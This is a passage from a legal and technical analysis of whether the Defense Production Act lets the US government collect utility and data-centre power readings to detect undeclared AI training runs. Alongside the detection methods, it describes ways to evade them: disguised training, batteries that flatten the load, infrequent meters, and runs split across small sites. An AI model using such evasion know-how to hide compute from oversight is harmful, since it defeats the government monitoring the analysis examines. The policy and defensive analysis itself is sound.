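Neither experiment used a utility's or a landlord's meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a whole facility's meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Their program looks for that rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute windows, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

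A 1 percent false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, because a day contains 288 such windows. By combining a full day's windows, Kimpson and colleagues cut the rate to about 0.1 percent per day and still caught 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise they found. In a small-scale test, that disguise required 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

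The main obstacle is that most commercial meters record too infrequently. The method requires at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. About 85 percent of American commercial meters are smart meters, according to Parshall, but they record usage every 15 minutes or every hour. A 15-minute reading hides the rhythm of training by averaging roughly 900 cycles into one number.

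The facility data were simulated, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real training cluster with an outside meter. Some innocent work, such as large batches of inference, draws power in a similar pattern to training. An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge with each cycle, so that the meter shows a flat load. Some may do that anyway to protect the grid.

From slower readings, such as ordinary interval data, an official could probably see that a hall had become busy on a certain date and stayed busy for two months. That would be a good reason to ask the developer what it was doing, but it would not show that the developer was training a model. Training does tend to push hardware closer to its limit. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which training left about 3 percent of the rated power unused at its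 peaks, against 21 percent for inference. But those peaks are brief, so a 15-minute average smooths them out, and a popular chatbot can also keep its servers busy all day.

### Finding an undeclared cluster

Parshall's research deals with a much smaller target, a group of 16 H100s that draws about 26 kilowatts at the meter, including cooling. About 943,000 American commercial buildings have an average load above 25 kilowatts, so size alone does not narrow the search much. The daily pattern of use narrows it more, because a training cluster runs around the clock while most businesses use far less power at night. Parshall measures this with the *load factor*, which is average load divided by peak load. Among 796 measured buildings averaging 50 kilowatts or more, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

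Utilities already use electricity readings to find computing equipment. In 2018, the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency miners in homes by watching for sustained jumps in electricity use.

A small cluster is much harder to find behind the meter of a large factory or hospital, and Parshall would rely on random inspections there. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 such sites. If inspectors never overlooked a cluster on a visit, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. The sites would exchange data at about 1 gigabit per second, far below the proposed rule's threshold of 300, so the rule would not have counted them as one cluster, even though the model they trained might have been reportable.

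A cluster at the threshold is too big to hide in an ordinary building. Parshall notes that satellites readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, and that only around fifty American industrial sites average 150 megawatts or more. The government could check those sites one by one, but it would have more trouble working out which known data centers contained a reportable cluster. Parshall's method does not address this because it takes the list of declared data centers as given.

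The search also gets harder as chips improve. A Rubin cluster that passes the threshold in 8-bit operations needs only 14 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses among the customers with similarly continuous loads. A utility usually knows which of its customers are paper mills, so its customer list may be as useful as its meter readings.

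### The smallest useful request

Most of what the government could learn from a utility does not require detailed readings. Parshall's search uses only average load and load factor, and anyone can calculate both from a month's total energy and its highest load. The smallest useful request depends on the purpose:

- To check a declared cluster, the government would need the chip model and number of chips from the owner. It would also need the month's energy and highest 15-minute load from whoever meters the hall. It would have to specify a number format, or two owners with identical machines could report different computing power.
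- To look for undeclared clusters, it would need each large customer's name, address, type of business, monthly energy and highest load from the utility, plus the output of any generator on the site. A colocation provider would supply the name, energy and highest load for each large tenant. To include a Rubin cluster that passes the threshold only in 4-bit operations, "large" would have to mean an average of about 5 megawatts, and less each year.
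- To see when machines are in heavy use, it would need 15-minute or hourly averages for the hall. Fifteen-minute data come to 2,880 readings a month, which raises privacy questions that two monthly figures mostly avoid.
- To learn whether the heavy use is training, it could ask the developer for the start date, end date and number of chips used in each large run. That is one line per run.

If the government did not trust the developer's answer to the last question, it would need about 5 million readings a month from a meter the developer does not control. A utility meter that records every 15 minutes cannot supply these, so someone would have to install a faster meter and store its readings.

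## The case that Section 705 reaches data-center operators and utilities

The 2023 order did not name colocation providers or utilities, the companies with the most useful independent electricity readings. Under a broad interpretation of Section 705, the government can already demand those readings, and Biden chose to ask for less than the statute allowed. Section 705 does not mention electricity, landlords or computers, so this interpretation depends on definitions elsewhere in the Defense Production Act.

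### Who counts as a "person"

The President may use Section 705 to obtain information from "any person". Under 50 U.S.C. 4552, that term "includes an individual, corporation, partnership, association, or any other organized group of persons". It also covers their legal successors and representatives, and "any State or local government or agency thereof".

Colocation providers and investor-owned utilities are ordinarily corporations or partnerships, so they are plainly persons. A city-owned utility is also a person, because the definition includes local governments. This should hold whether the city runs the utility as a department or through a separate board.

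An electric cooperative belongs to the customers it serves and is usually a nonprofit corporation. The statute makes no exception for nonprofits, and neither do BIS's current rules. eCFR's *§ 702.6 Definitions* does not limit corporations to those that exist to make a profit, and it gives labor unions and charities as examples of an organized group. A rural electric cooperative is surely a person under these rules, as a labor union is.

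It is less certain that Section 705 covers federally owned power suppliers, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. The statutory definition lists state and local governments but omits the federal government. BIS added federal agencies to its own definition in 2015. It reasoned in the Federal Register that the word "includes" implies an incomplete list, and that Congress expected BIS to identify the kinds of organizations likely to hold relevant information. The question may never matter, since a president has easier ways to get figures from a federal body.

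Section 705 limits whom the government may ask, but it does not require the information to be about the person who provides it. This matters because a landlord or utility would be reporting on someone else's electricity use. BIS already treats such questions as normal. Its surveys may ask about a company's customers and sources of supply, and its rules give the example of a list of the customers who order a particular product.

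### How electricity comes within the Act

The information must also serve some function under the DPA, but Section 705 lets the President judge what is necessary "in his discretion". On the broad reading, a court should ask only whether the information is reasonably connected to that function.

In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A court would therefore decide what "person" means without deferring to BIS. But the Court also accepted that Congress can expressly leave a judgment to the executive branch, and Section 705's phrase "in his discretion" looks like an example.

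The definition of "national defense" has the clearest connection to electricity. It covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", which treats power plants like tank factories. It also includes homeland security, stockpiling, space, "any directly related activity" and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

Congress added the words about critical infrastructure in December 2003, in the same law that added industry studies to Section 705. It is therefore reasonable to read the two together, which would let BIS study whether an industry can keep critical infrastructure running. The Act defines critical infrastructure as physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security. The electric grid clearly qualifies. Some data centers probably do too, though it would be hard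 to argue that all of them do.

Since 1980, the Act has also designated energy a "strategic and critical material". Congress specified that this designation gives the President no new authority over the "mandatory allocation or pricing" of electricity or other energy, but a demand for meter readings neither allocates energy nor sets its price. Although the designation doesn't create a power to collect information either, it makes it easier to argue that the President needs to know how much energy there is and who is using it.

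The Act's opening findings support the same argument. Congress found it "necessary and appropriate to assure the availability of domestic energy supplies" for national defense needs, according to the U.S. Code. It also endorsed energy conservation and better technology for storing and distributing energy. These findings do not authorize anything by themselves, but a government lawyer would quote them.

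The definition of national defense mentions energy production but not energy use, which is what a data center's meter measures. The broad reading therefore relies on the phrase "any directly related activity". A utility cannot plan how much electricity to produce without knowing how much its customers will use, so large loads seem directly related to production. This reading is plausible, but a court would have to accept the extra step from use to production.

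### A landlord, an investor-owned utility and a city

Suppose BIS begins a study of whether American data centers could supply enough computing for the armed forces during a war. It sends a questionnaire to a colocation provider, which must report each hall's maximum power, its tenant's name, and its monthly energy use and peak load.

The Act's definitions fit the provider's business well. "Facilities" means all types of buildings and structures, along with services relating to their use. The only exclusions are farms, places of worship and private homes. A data center is a building, and cooling is a service relating to its use. "Services" covers any effort "needed for or incidental to" the use of a critical technology item. The President may designate any technology as critical if it is essential to the national defense. If a president designated AI as critical, then housing and powering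 AI servers would probably count as services.

A study of capacity also gives BIS a reason to ask for metered energy. As in the drug survey, it could ask how much of each facility's capacity is in use. For a data center, one measure is the metered load divided by the maximum load the building can supply. If a hall rated at 40 megawatts never draws more than 10, the government might be able to use the rest in an emergency. BIS could therefore justify asking for monthly figures without mentioning the detection of training runs.

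An investor-owned utility doesn't run the computers, but its business fits the Act's language on energy more closely. The government could ask it to list every customer averaging more than 5 megawatts, with each one's monthly energy use and peak load, perhaps to find out whether a region has enough power for a new munitions plant. The region's total generating capacity would not be enough to determine this, because other customers might already be using most of it.

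BIS claims that it can survey companies with only a remote connection to an industry, including those "distributing" or "utilizing" a product. That could include a utility, even if the utility objects that it has nothing to do with AI. The utility might be only three transactions away from the military: it sells power to a data center's landlord, who leases a hall to an AI developer, who sells the Defense Department access to a model.

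A city-owned utility would hold the same records and could receive the same form. Its public status raises a constitutional issue that the other two do not face, because the Supreme Court does not allow Congress to commandeer state and local governments to carry out federal programs. A demand for records sent to every large utility, public or private, should be easier to defend than one sent only to cities. BIS already says that its surveys may go to government agencies, and the statute names local governments. The city would therefore have trouble arguing that Congress did not mean to include it, and would have to rely on the constitutional objection.

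### Who could send the request

Commerce and Energy both have standing authority from earlier presidents, and the revocation of the 2023 order did not remove it.

President Obama's 2012 order instructs Commerce to analyze industries, and Commerce can rely on that instruction, as BIS does for its surveys. As reprinted in the U.S. Code, the same section also instructs Commerce to analyze how national emergencies could affect production, "taking into account the entire production system, including shortages of resources". This second instruction suits electricity better, because a lack of electricity that kept data centers from running in an emergency would be a shortage of a resource.

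The Energy Department can rely on its Title I powers under the same order. Those powers expressly cover energy use, which helps because the word "use" is missing from the statute. Before using them, the Energy Secretary must determine in writing that an energy program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. An information request that followed such a determination would be clearly linked to the Act.

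For example, the Energy Secretary might want transformer manufacturers to fill utilities' orders first. Under the DPA's provisions for maximizing energy supplies, the government has to find that the equipment is scarce, critical and essential. It could reasonably ask utilities how much new load was waiting for transformers and how much of that load came from data centers.

There is also an older delegation, which President Nixon signed after the 1973 oil embargo. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 11790* (1974), as President Carter amended it in 1978, the Energy Secretary may exercise all the President's DPA powers over the "production, conservation, use, control, distribution, and allocation of energy", except those in Section 708, which concerns voluntary agreements between companies. The order expressly allows the Secretary to act without approval from the President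 or any other official. Read literally, it gives the Secretary all of the President's Section 705 powers for anything to do with electricity use.

It is less clear how much of the 1974 order is still in effect. Obama did not revoke it in 2012, and he preserved earlier orders except where they were inconsistent with his own. The U.S. Code still lists it in the notes under Section 705. But the White House does not seem to have considered it sufficient. In March, Trump amended the 2012 order so that Energy could share some DPA powers over energy with Commerce, which he had little need to do if Energy already had them all. Perhaps the 2012 order had displaced the 1974 one wherever it gave an energy power to another department. It did not give another department the power to collect energy data, so that part of the 1974 delegation probably survives.

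Neither department appears to need a new presidential order. In a 2025 Federal Register notice, BIS described its surveys as mandatory and cited Section 705, the 2012 order and a 1988 order on emergency preparedness, without relying on the 2023 order. Covington describes the 2012 order as a standing delegation rather than an emergency measure, so neither department would have to wait for a crisis to conduct a survey.

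The White House's March order removed another possible obstacle for the Department of Energy. Trump's 2025 declaration of an energy emergency had suggested that agencies should recommend certain actions to the President before using emergency powers. The March order clarifies that an agency head doesn't have to do this when a president has already delegated the authority.

Energy would still have to prepare before running its own survey, because Part 702, which BIS wrote to meet Section 705's requirement for regulations, does not cover other departments' surveys. It might be simplest for Energy to act as BIS's partner, as the health department did for the drug survey. Energy could tell BIS what it needed to know about the grid, and BIS could send the forms under its own rules and pursue companies that did not answer.

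On the broad reading, a new order is optional, but it could still be useful. The President could use one to tell the two departments to work together, set a threshold in megawatts and state why the country needs the information. A court might also take the request more seriously if the President had personally found it necessary.

### The telecommunications survey of 2011

The best precedent for surveying infrastructure companies is probably a BIS survey from 2011. In April of that year, Commerce sent a questionnaire to telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. Commerce required them to detail the foreign-made hardware and software on their networks. It also asked about security incidents, such as the discovery of "unauthorized electronic hardware" or of equipment that could copy or redirect data. The Washington Examiner's *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom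 spyware*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, described the survey as a hunt for Chinese cyber-spying. Fierce Network's *Commerce Department probed carriers over Chinese equipment security concerns* reported that dozens of companies received it, including software and IT firms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on Section 705 for its 2011 survey, which included questions about spyware. BIS wrote in its supporting statement that its assessments "usually focus on industrial, financial and economic issues", and the spyware questions went well beyond those. The survey therefore gives some support to the idea that BIS may use an industry study to look for a security threat, as well as to count factories and workers.

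The questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Information Network Infrastructure Survey*, had separate parts for a company's facilities and services and for the equipment and software it bought. The results apparently went into the Bureau's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment Telecommunications Industry Infrastructure*. According to that assessment, the 89 network operators that provided information included data-center operators.

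BIS has used the DPA to question data-center operators before. Asking a colocation provider about its halls, electrical equipment and total power use would not go much further.

The precedent is weaker for tenants' meter readings. BIS asked companies about their own networks, whereas a tenant's readings reveal what another company is doing with its own machines. The assessment also excluded equipment used by carriers' business customers and equipment serving homes. BIS requested data from 2008 to 2010 and a projection in a single questionnaire, so the assessment is not a model for regular reporting. Nobody seems to have tested it in court, so it shows how BIS reads Section 705 but not whether a judge would agree.

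### Data collection during the Korean War

In the early 1950s, the government used Section 705 extensively to collect information from civilian businesses. Until 1992, the section included a paragraph on information that the Office of Price Stabilization had obtained under it and had not made public by April 30, 1953. The Office ran the wartime price controls, which covered ordinary goods as well as weapons. Congress clearly understood that officials had used Section 705 to collect commercial information only indirectly connected to the fighting.

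Electric utilities were part of the mobilization too. The Interior Department's Defense Electric Power Administration dealt with the industry's expansion and its need for scarce metals, and presumably needed utilities' demand forecasts to do so. There does not appear to be a well-documented case of the agency using Section 705 to obtain individual customers' meter readings, and utilities may have supplied most of the information it wanted in order to get their steel and copper.

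These examples give the broad reading limited support. They support the view that Congress wrote Section 705 for the whole economy. But the price controls depended on a part of the Act that Congress later allowed to lapse, and a wartime request for a utility's total demand is very different from a peacetime request for one customer's load.

### Defense money for the grid in 2026

The current administration has made the link between electricity and defense much more explicit. After the March order, Trump issued several determinations about energy under the DPA. In April he found that natural gas capacity was critical to sustaining American defense operations. A separate determination describes "grid infrastructure", including transformers and transmission lines, as "essential to the national defense", according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*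 (2026).

The determinations made projects eligible for a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025 for DPA purchases. In October the Energy Department said it would put up to $50 million toward a two-year project in Virginia and West Virginia. The project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity for customers of Appalachian Power, an investor-owned utility. The company expected to receive $40 million of that to upgrade 14 miles of lines around Lynchburg. Boudreau reported in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026) that the department turned to the fund as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out.

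One threshold cluster of H100s at full power would use about 170 of the 290 megawatts. A few new data centers could use up all the extra capacity, so the Energy Department would have good reason to ask Appalachian Power about its largest customers if it wanted to know whether the lines were worth the money.

This funding improves the legal case because, under the 2012 order, departments that use the DPA's funding powers also have Section 705's subpoena power for that work. The Energy Department can therefore say that it needs a utility's load data to administer the Act's funding program, without relying on an industry study. That reason comes close to the plain words of Section 705's first sentence.

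The argument is strongest for utilities that receive the money or serve the same area. It is weaker if the Energy Department asks every utility for the load of every data center. It is weaker still if the department's real purpose is to find out who is training AI models, because the load data would then have little to do with choosing transmission projects.

A judge might also be skeptical of the determinations. Roll Call described the fund as "a piggy bank of sorts", and several of the projects were in districts or states with competitive elections. Energy officials also justified the projects as a way to reduce consumers' bills. These facts don't make the determinations invalid, but they suggest that the label "national defense" has become easy to apply, and a court might want to examine the basis for it before allowing the government to compel private records.

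### The Institute for Law & AI's analysis

The most relevant legal analysis is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). It reviews existing laws that the government might use to track or license advanced AI and ranks them by likely usefulness, with the DPA first.

LawAI considers Section 705 a broad power that the government could, in theory, use to justify a wide range of efforts to track AI hardware and the creation of AI models. It notes that BIS assessed the American AI sector as early as 1994. It also calls two of the critics' arguments against the 2023 order "legally dubious": that the DPA concerns production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency.

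Tracking hardware is similar to what an official would do with electricity readings, so the reasoning extends fairly naturally to a colocation provider. But the memorandum's discussion of the DPA does not mention landlords, utilities or meter readings. LawAI was defending reports from the companies that build the models, and a reader could accept its whole argument and still doubt that a utility must report on its customers.

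In the memorandum, LawAI also expressed substantial reservations about the 2023 order. It found the order's "aggressive" peacetime use of Section 705 historically unusual and thought it raised potentially troubling questions of executive overreach. It also found the ongoing reporting requirement striking, because BIS's earlier surveys had covered an industry at a particular time. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to monthly meter readings.

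LawAI declined to estimate how a lawsuit would turn out because too much would depend on the details. It also said it had deliberately included authorities that were unlikely to be used or that would face serious legal challenges. Its short answer to whether existing law could support a complete system for tracking and licensing AI was "no". That answer does not settle whether the government could require reporting on electricity, which is much more modest than licensing. Still, LawAI's support for the broad reading is more cautious than its ranking of the DPA might suggest.

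CSET took a similar position in its summary of Baker's 2021 brief, arguing that the DPA extends beyond military equipment and that its application to AI "can be substantial". It would reserve the most drastic powers, such as allocation, for emergencies, but thought the government might well make fuller use of the others now.

### Gaps in the text

Several parts of the argument depend on what Congress left out.

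The 2003 amendment refers to the "United States industrial base", which the Act does not define. The Act does define the "domestic industrial base", as domestic sources that provide, or could reasonably be expected to provide, materials or services for national defense requirements in peacetime or war. That sounds broad enough to include a utility, but the Act separately defines a "domestic source" by reference to work under a federal contract for a critical component or critical technology item. If a court applied that definition, a utility or data-center landlord with no such contract might fall outside the industrial base.

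The government has a decent answer. Congress used a different phrase in Section 705, so the narrow definition need not apply. The narrow reading would also make the words "reasonably expected to provide" meaningless, since they seem to include companies that do not yet have a contract. And BIS has surveyed remote suppliers for decades without limiting itself to federal contractors. Still, a utility's lawyers would probably argue for the narrow reading, because it comes from the Act's definitions.

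The Act is also vague about how often the government may ask for information. Section 705 refers to "the keeping of such records", which implies a duty that lasts for some time. The Act's opening policy statement says that agencies responsible for defense acquisition should "continuously assess" the industrial base, and the 2012 order directs agencies to do so "on an ongoing basis". These phrases make regular reporting easier to defend. But neither of the last two sets an interval, and an agency can assess an industry continuously without making every company report continuously.

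Section 705 also does not address state laws that require utilities to keep customer data private. BIS's rule that a survey overrides non-disclosure agreements covers only private contracts, but a valid federal demand would ordinarily prevail over a conflicting state law. In 1951, in another part of the Act, Congress limited the President's authority to regulate natural gas where a state agency was already handling the matter. The provision no longer contained that limit after Congress rewrote it in 1992. A supporter of the broad reading could point out that Congress knew how to protect state-regulated utilities and wrote no such protection into Section 705.

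## The case that Section 705 cannot be used for oversight of AI training

Critics of the 2023 order read Section 705 much more narrowly. They focus on its requirement that the information serve "the enforcement or the administration of this chapter", meaning the DPA. They argue that the DPA is about producing and supplying things, so the government cannot use Section 705 to find out who is training an AI model.

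Most of the critics objected to the reports that Biden wanted from AI developers and cluster owners, and two of them objected in 2026 to compulsory government testing of models. They were not writing about electricity readings, so their arguments would have to be extended to cover a utility.

Most of the opposition came from Republicans in Congress, Republican state attorneys general and free-market research groups. The trade associations that commented on the proposed rule were milder. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for less frequent reports without disputing the government's authority to require them, and SIIA treated Commerce's expertise as a good reason for the department's role under the DPA. NetChoice (2024), another technology trade group, argued that only Congress can enact laws regulating AI development, but it was commenting on guidance from the National Institute of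 Standards and Technology, not on Section 705.

### What counts as administering the Act

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives the fullest version of the narrow reading. Mehra accepts that Section 705 is broadly worded and gives the President significant discretion, but limits that discretion to information that serves the Act's purpose, which Mehra understands as making critical goods and services available for national defense. A steel mill's delivery records under a Navy contract serve that purpose, but the results of a red-team test do not obviously do so if the government isn't buying, allocating or subsidizing the model.

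Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, testified to a House subcommittee that the Act addresses one specific national security risk, that American industry will be unable to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. Biden's order did not identify any such shortfall, and it described AI capabilities as advancing at a "rapid speed". Mehra similarly argues that AI is "not in short supply".

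Critics also argue from the structure of the Act. According to *Kicking the Tires*, a Lawfare article by Ball and Frazier (2026), Titles I and III contain the powers to direct and fund production, while Title VII is a "potpourri" of provisions that help the government administer the Act. On this view, it would be odd for Congress to have put a power to supervise a new technology in Title VII. Ball and Frazier think the government should use its information-gathering power to find weak points in supply chains that matter in a war or similar emergency.

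According to the Utah Attorney General's announcement, twenty state attorneys general made the same objection more bluntly in a February 2024 letter to Commerce. They argued that the President could order the production of materials for military defense but could not supervise the development of AI. In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent because he had invoked it to get information from AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

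LawAI replied that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as machining the parts. It cited a 2018 BIS study of the supply chain for the C-17, an Air Force cargo plane. The study devoted more than ten pages to what manufacturers spent on physical security and cybersecurity. A product's vulnerabilities can therefore be a legitimate subject for a Section 705 survey.

This reply works best for products that the armed forces use, such as the C-17, and might not cover a consumer chatbot. The distinction matters less now than it did in 2023, because the Defense Department has contracts with several leading AI companies. BIS could ask whether those companies can reliably supply the models the department depends on, which closely resembles an ordinary question about defense production.

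The argument from shortage also has a weakness, because the government may not know whether there is a shortage until it asks. Its inquiry would still count as a study if it found plenty of capacity.

Some of the critics' factual claims are out of date too. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* found an "incredibly limited provable nexus" between AI and national defense. It noted that a $5 million prize for a model that could win a gold medal at the Math Olympiad was still unclaimed, and that designing weapons of mass destruction was far beyond that. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. By May 2026, according to Ball and Frazier, Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos could, with some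 reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

A court would probably now accept that advanced AI matters to national defense. It would still have to decide whether a particular report helps the government administer the Act, and a report does not necessarily do so just because AI is dangerous.

#### Whether there has to be an emergency

Several opponents argued that the President can use the DPA only in an emergency. Senator Mike Rounds said there was no national emergency on AI (Politico, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024). At the hearing where Chilson testified, Representative Nancy Mace said that if AI is an emergency, it is not a temporary one, so the new powers would have no natural end (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

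The objection to using Section 705 without an emergency is the critics' weakest argument, because the section does not mention an emergency. Mehra quotes another part of the Act, which refers to meeting defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". BIS has also run its surveys in peacetime for decades. Mace's concern about duration is more serious, but it applies to permanent reporting, not to the lack of an emergency.

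### Studying an industry and monitoring it

Even if AI falls within the Act, studying an industry is different from monitoring it. Someone studying industrial capacity might ask how many large computing clusters American companies own and what limits their growth, while someone monitoring AI training would ask whether the cluster at a particular address is training a model this month.

Chilson warned that the order would let the government surveil an entire industry for risks unrelated to production, according to The Washington Times (2024). Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, helped the critics' case in January 2024 when she said Commerce was using the DPA to make companies share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with safety data for the department to review (quoted by LawAI). BIS would not normally need to know about every new batch a factory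 starts in order to assess the factory's capacity.

The government's best answer is the sentence Congress added in 2003, which expressly lets the President obtain information for industry studies. Chilson noted that such studies usually help the government decide where to spend Title III money, and argued that Biden's order did nothing to expand AI production. But the 2003 sentence does not require a study to lead to spending. The study must assess the capabilities of the industrial base "to support the national defense", which the government can do without deciding in advance to buy anything.

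The sentence also begins by stating that the President's authority "includes" industry studies, so Section 705 must cover some other inquiries. That doesn't help the government much with AI training, because those inquiries still have to serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, and nothing in the Act regulates the training of AI models.

In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz objected that the reports on models and clusters were novel requirements that "Congress never expressly enacted into law". This is true, but Congress never expressly enacted a survey of drug ingredients or telecommunications equipment either. It gave the President a general power to require reports without listing industries. Cruz's objection is therefore stronger against the purpose of the AI reports than against the choice of industry.

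#### Collecting facts and regulating conduct

The critics often described the reports as regulation. NTU called them a "backdoor licensing regime", and to Mehra they seemed better suited to designing future rules than to producing anything for defense. Mehra also argued that preparing detailed disclosures could delay new models, which would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

A company that needs a license has to wait for permission, though, whereas one that had filed a report under Section 4.2 could have carried on training. The section gave Commerce no power to stop a training run because it disliked what a company reported. The reporting requirement could have changed companies' behavior indirectly, for example by making them more cautious about tests whose results the government would see, but many federal reporting requirements have indirect effects like this.

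The distinction is clearer for a utility. If BIS asked for two monthly figures for each large customer, the utility could keep supplying electricity as before. It would have some clerical costs, and its customers would lose some privacy.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, a court expects clear authority from Congress before it lets the executive branch make a decision of great economic or political significance. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on vague or modest wording in a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act to make the power industry shift from coal toward other sources of electricity.

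Mehra thinks a court might apply the doctrine to Biden's order. Earlier presidents had mostly used the DPA for shortages of tangible goods, so a court might find it unusual to use the law for reporting on AI models. Mehra had no figure for the cost but thought that compliance staff and delayed products could make it significant. AI was also politically prominent. In 2024, legislators in 45 states introduced 694 bills on it, and 80 became law. The Washington Times reported that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute made a similar argument at the 2024 hearing, saying that the administration had rushed to regulate without a distinct delegation of power.

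The cost of the reports looks small by the standards of these cases. BIS expected them to take 5,000 hours a year. At $500 an hour, that comes to $2.5 million, or $25 million if BIS underestimated the work by a factor of ten. The student-loan plan that the Supreme Court rejected in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) would have canceled about $430 billion of debt.

But a court would also consider how much power the government was claiming. If Section 705 allowed the government to monitor any private activity that might someday threaten national security, the government could require regular reports from biology laboratories, drone clubs and software companies without a new law. The cost of the first reports would be a poor measure of that power's significance. This is probably the best version of the major questions argument, and it applies much more to a permanent monitoring system than to a single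 survey.

Mehra considers presidential orders somewhat safer than agency rules when they concern foreign affairs, where the President has constitutional powers of his own. For example, the Supreme Court did not apply the doctrine in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) when it upheld restrictions on entry to the United States. Mehra therefore expects courts to defer to a presidential order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

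That prediction is less certain after the Supreme Court's decision on President Trump's emergency tariffs. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Court used the major questions doctrine to strike down the core of the tariffs. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law about foreign threats, so invoking a foreign threat does not always protect a president from the doctrine. Still, a questionnaire does not tax a large part of the economy, as the tariffs did.

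### Who interprets the statute after *Loper Bright*

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made a broad reading of Section 705 harder to defend. It overturned the 1984 *Chevron* decision, under which courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

Before 2024, for example, BIS's lawyers could have defended its surveys of remotely connected companies as a reasonable reading of "industrial base". Now they would have to persuade a judge that it is the best reading. The same standard would apply to their reading of "national defense", a term that matters even more here.

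The government still has some useful arguments after *Loper Bright*. The Court mentioned "appropriate" as a word Congress can use to leave room for judgment, and Section 705 uses it. A judge should therefore be reluctant to second-guess whether BIS needs three years of data rather than two. But the President's discretion is over what information the Act requires, and it probably doesn't extend to deciding the Act's purpose.

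The Court also said that an agency's interpretation may deserve respect if the agency has held it consistently. BIS has long conducted one-time studies, but it has no established practice of collecting quarterly reports on AI.

### How courts treat demands for information

Outside the DPA, courts usually enforce an agency's demand for information if it is relevant to a lawful purpose. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had told salt companies to file reports showing how they were complying with an order against them. The Supreme Court sided with the Commission, requiring that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand be reasonably definite and the information be reasonably relevant. The agency did not have to show that anyone had broken the law, and could investigate just to confirm that nobody had.

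This would help BIS if a company complained that a survey was burdensome or not very useful. It would help much less against the narrow reading, because under that reading BIS has no authority to make the inquiry. The Congressional Research Service describes an administrative subpoena as aiding an agency in "the performance of their duties", which means the agency must have a relevant duty. In *Morton Salt*, the Commission was checking compliance with an order it could enforce. BIS could not do the same here, because the DPA has no rule about training AI models.

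No court appears to have ruled on Section 705 in a case about AI. As of July 2024, LawAI knew of no lawsuit against Section 4.2 of Biden's order. Trump revoked the order six months later, which left opponents with little to challenge.

#### The February 2026 dispute with Anthropic

A different part of the Act nearly came to court in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic provide its Claude models without the company's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which would have been far more coercive than Biden's reporting requirements. According to Lawfare, by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

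The dispute exposed a possible limit on the Act. Rozenshtein, drawing on Baker's earlier work, argued that the DPA does not clearly allow the government to force a company to supply a product it doesn't already make. He thought the government would have a harder time demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude than demanding the existing model on different terms.

A utility might use a similar argument against a demand for new kinds of data. BIS could probably use its record-keeping power to make a utility save the readings its meters already produce. It would have a weaker case for requiring a meter fast enough to detect training, because Section 705 does not mention buying or installing equipment. The government could respond that keeping a record sometimes requires measuring something first. That seems reasonable for a simple measurement, but less so for expensive equipment whose only purpose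 is to monitor a customer.

Both Republicans and Democrats see limits in the Act's purpose. During the dispute, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said Congress had passed it to "mobilize the country's economic and industrial resources" for national security, not to help officials extort American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

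### When the recipient is a utility

Even the critics' reading of the Act favors a survey of utilities. NTU doubted that AI had much to do with national defense but accepted that energy security is "definitely related to national security". Mehra lists energy production among the subjects Congress expressly put into the Act, and gives protecting power grids from cyberattacks as an ordinary example of national security. Ball and Frazier would let the government look for weak points in supply chains. A shortage of electricity could be a weak point for a shipyard, a drug factory or a data center that serves the armed forces.

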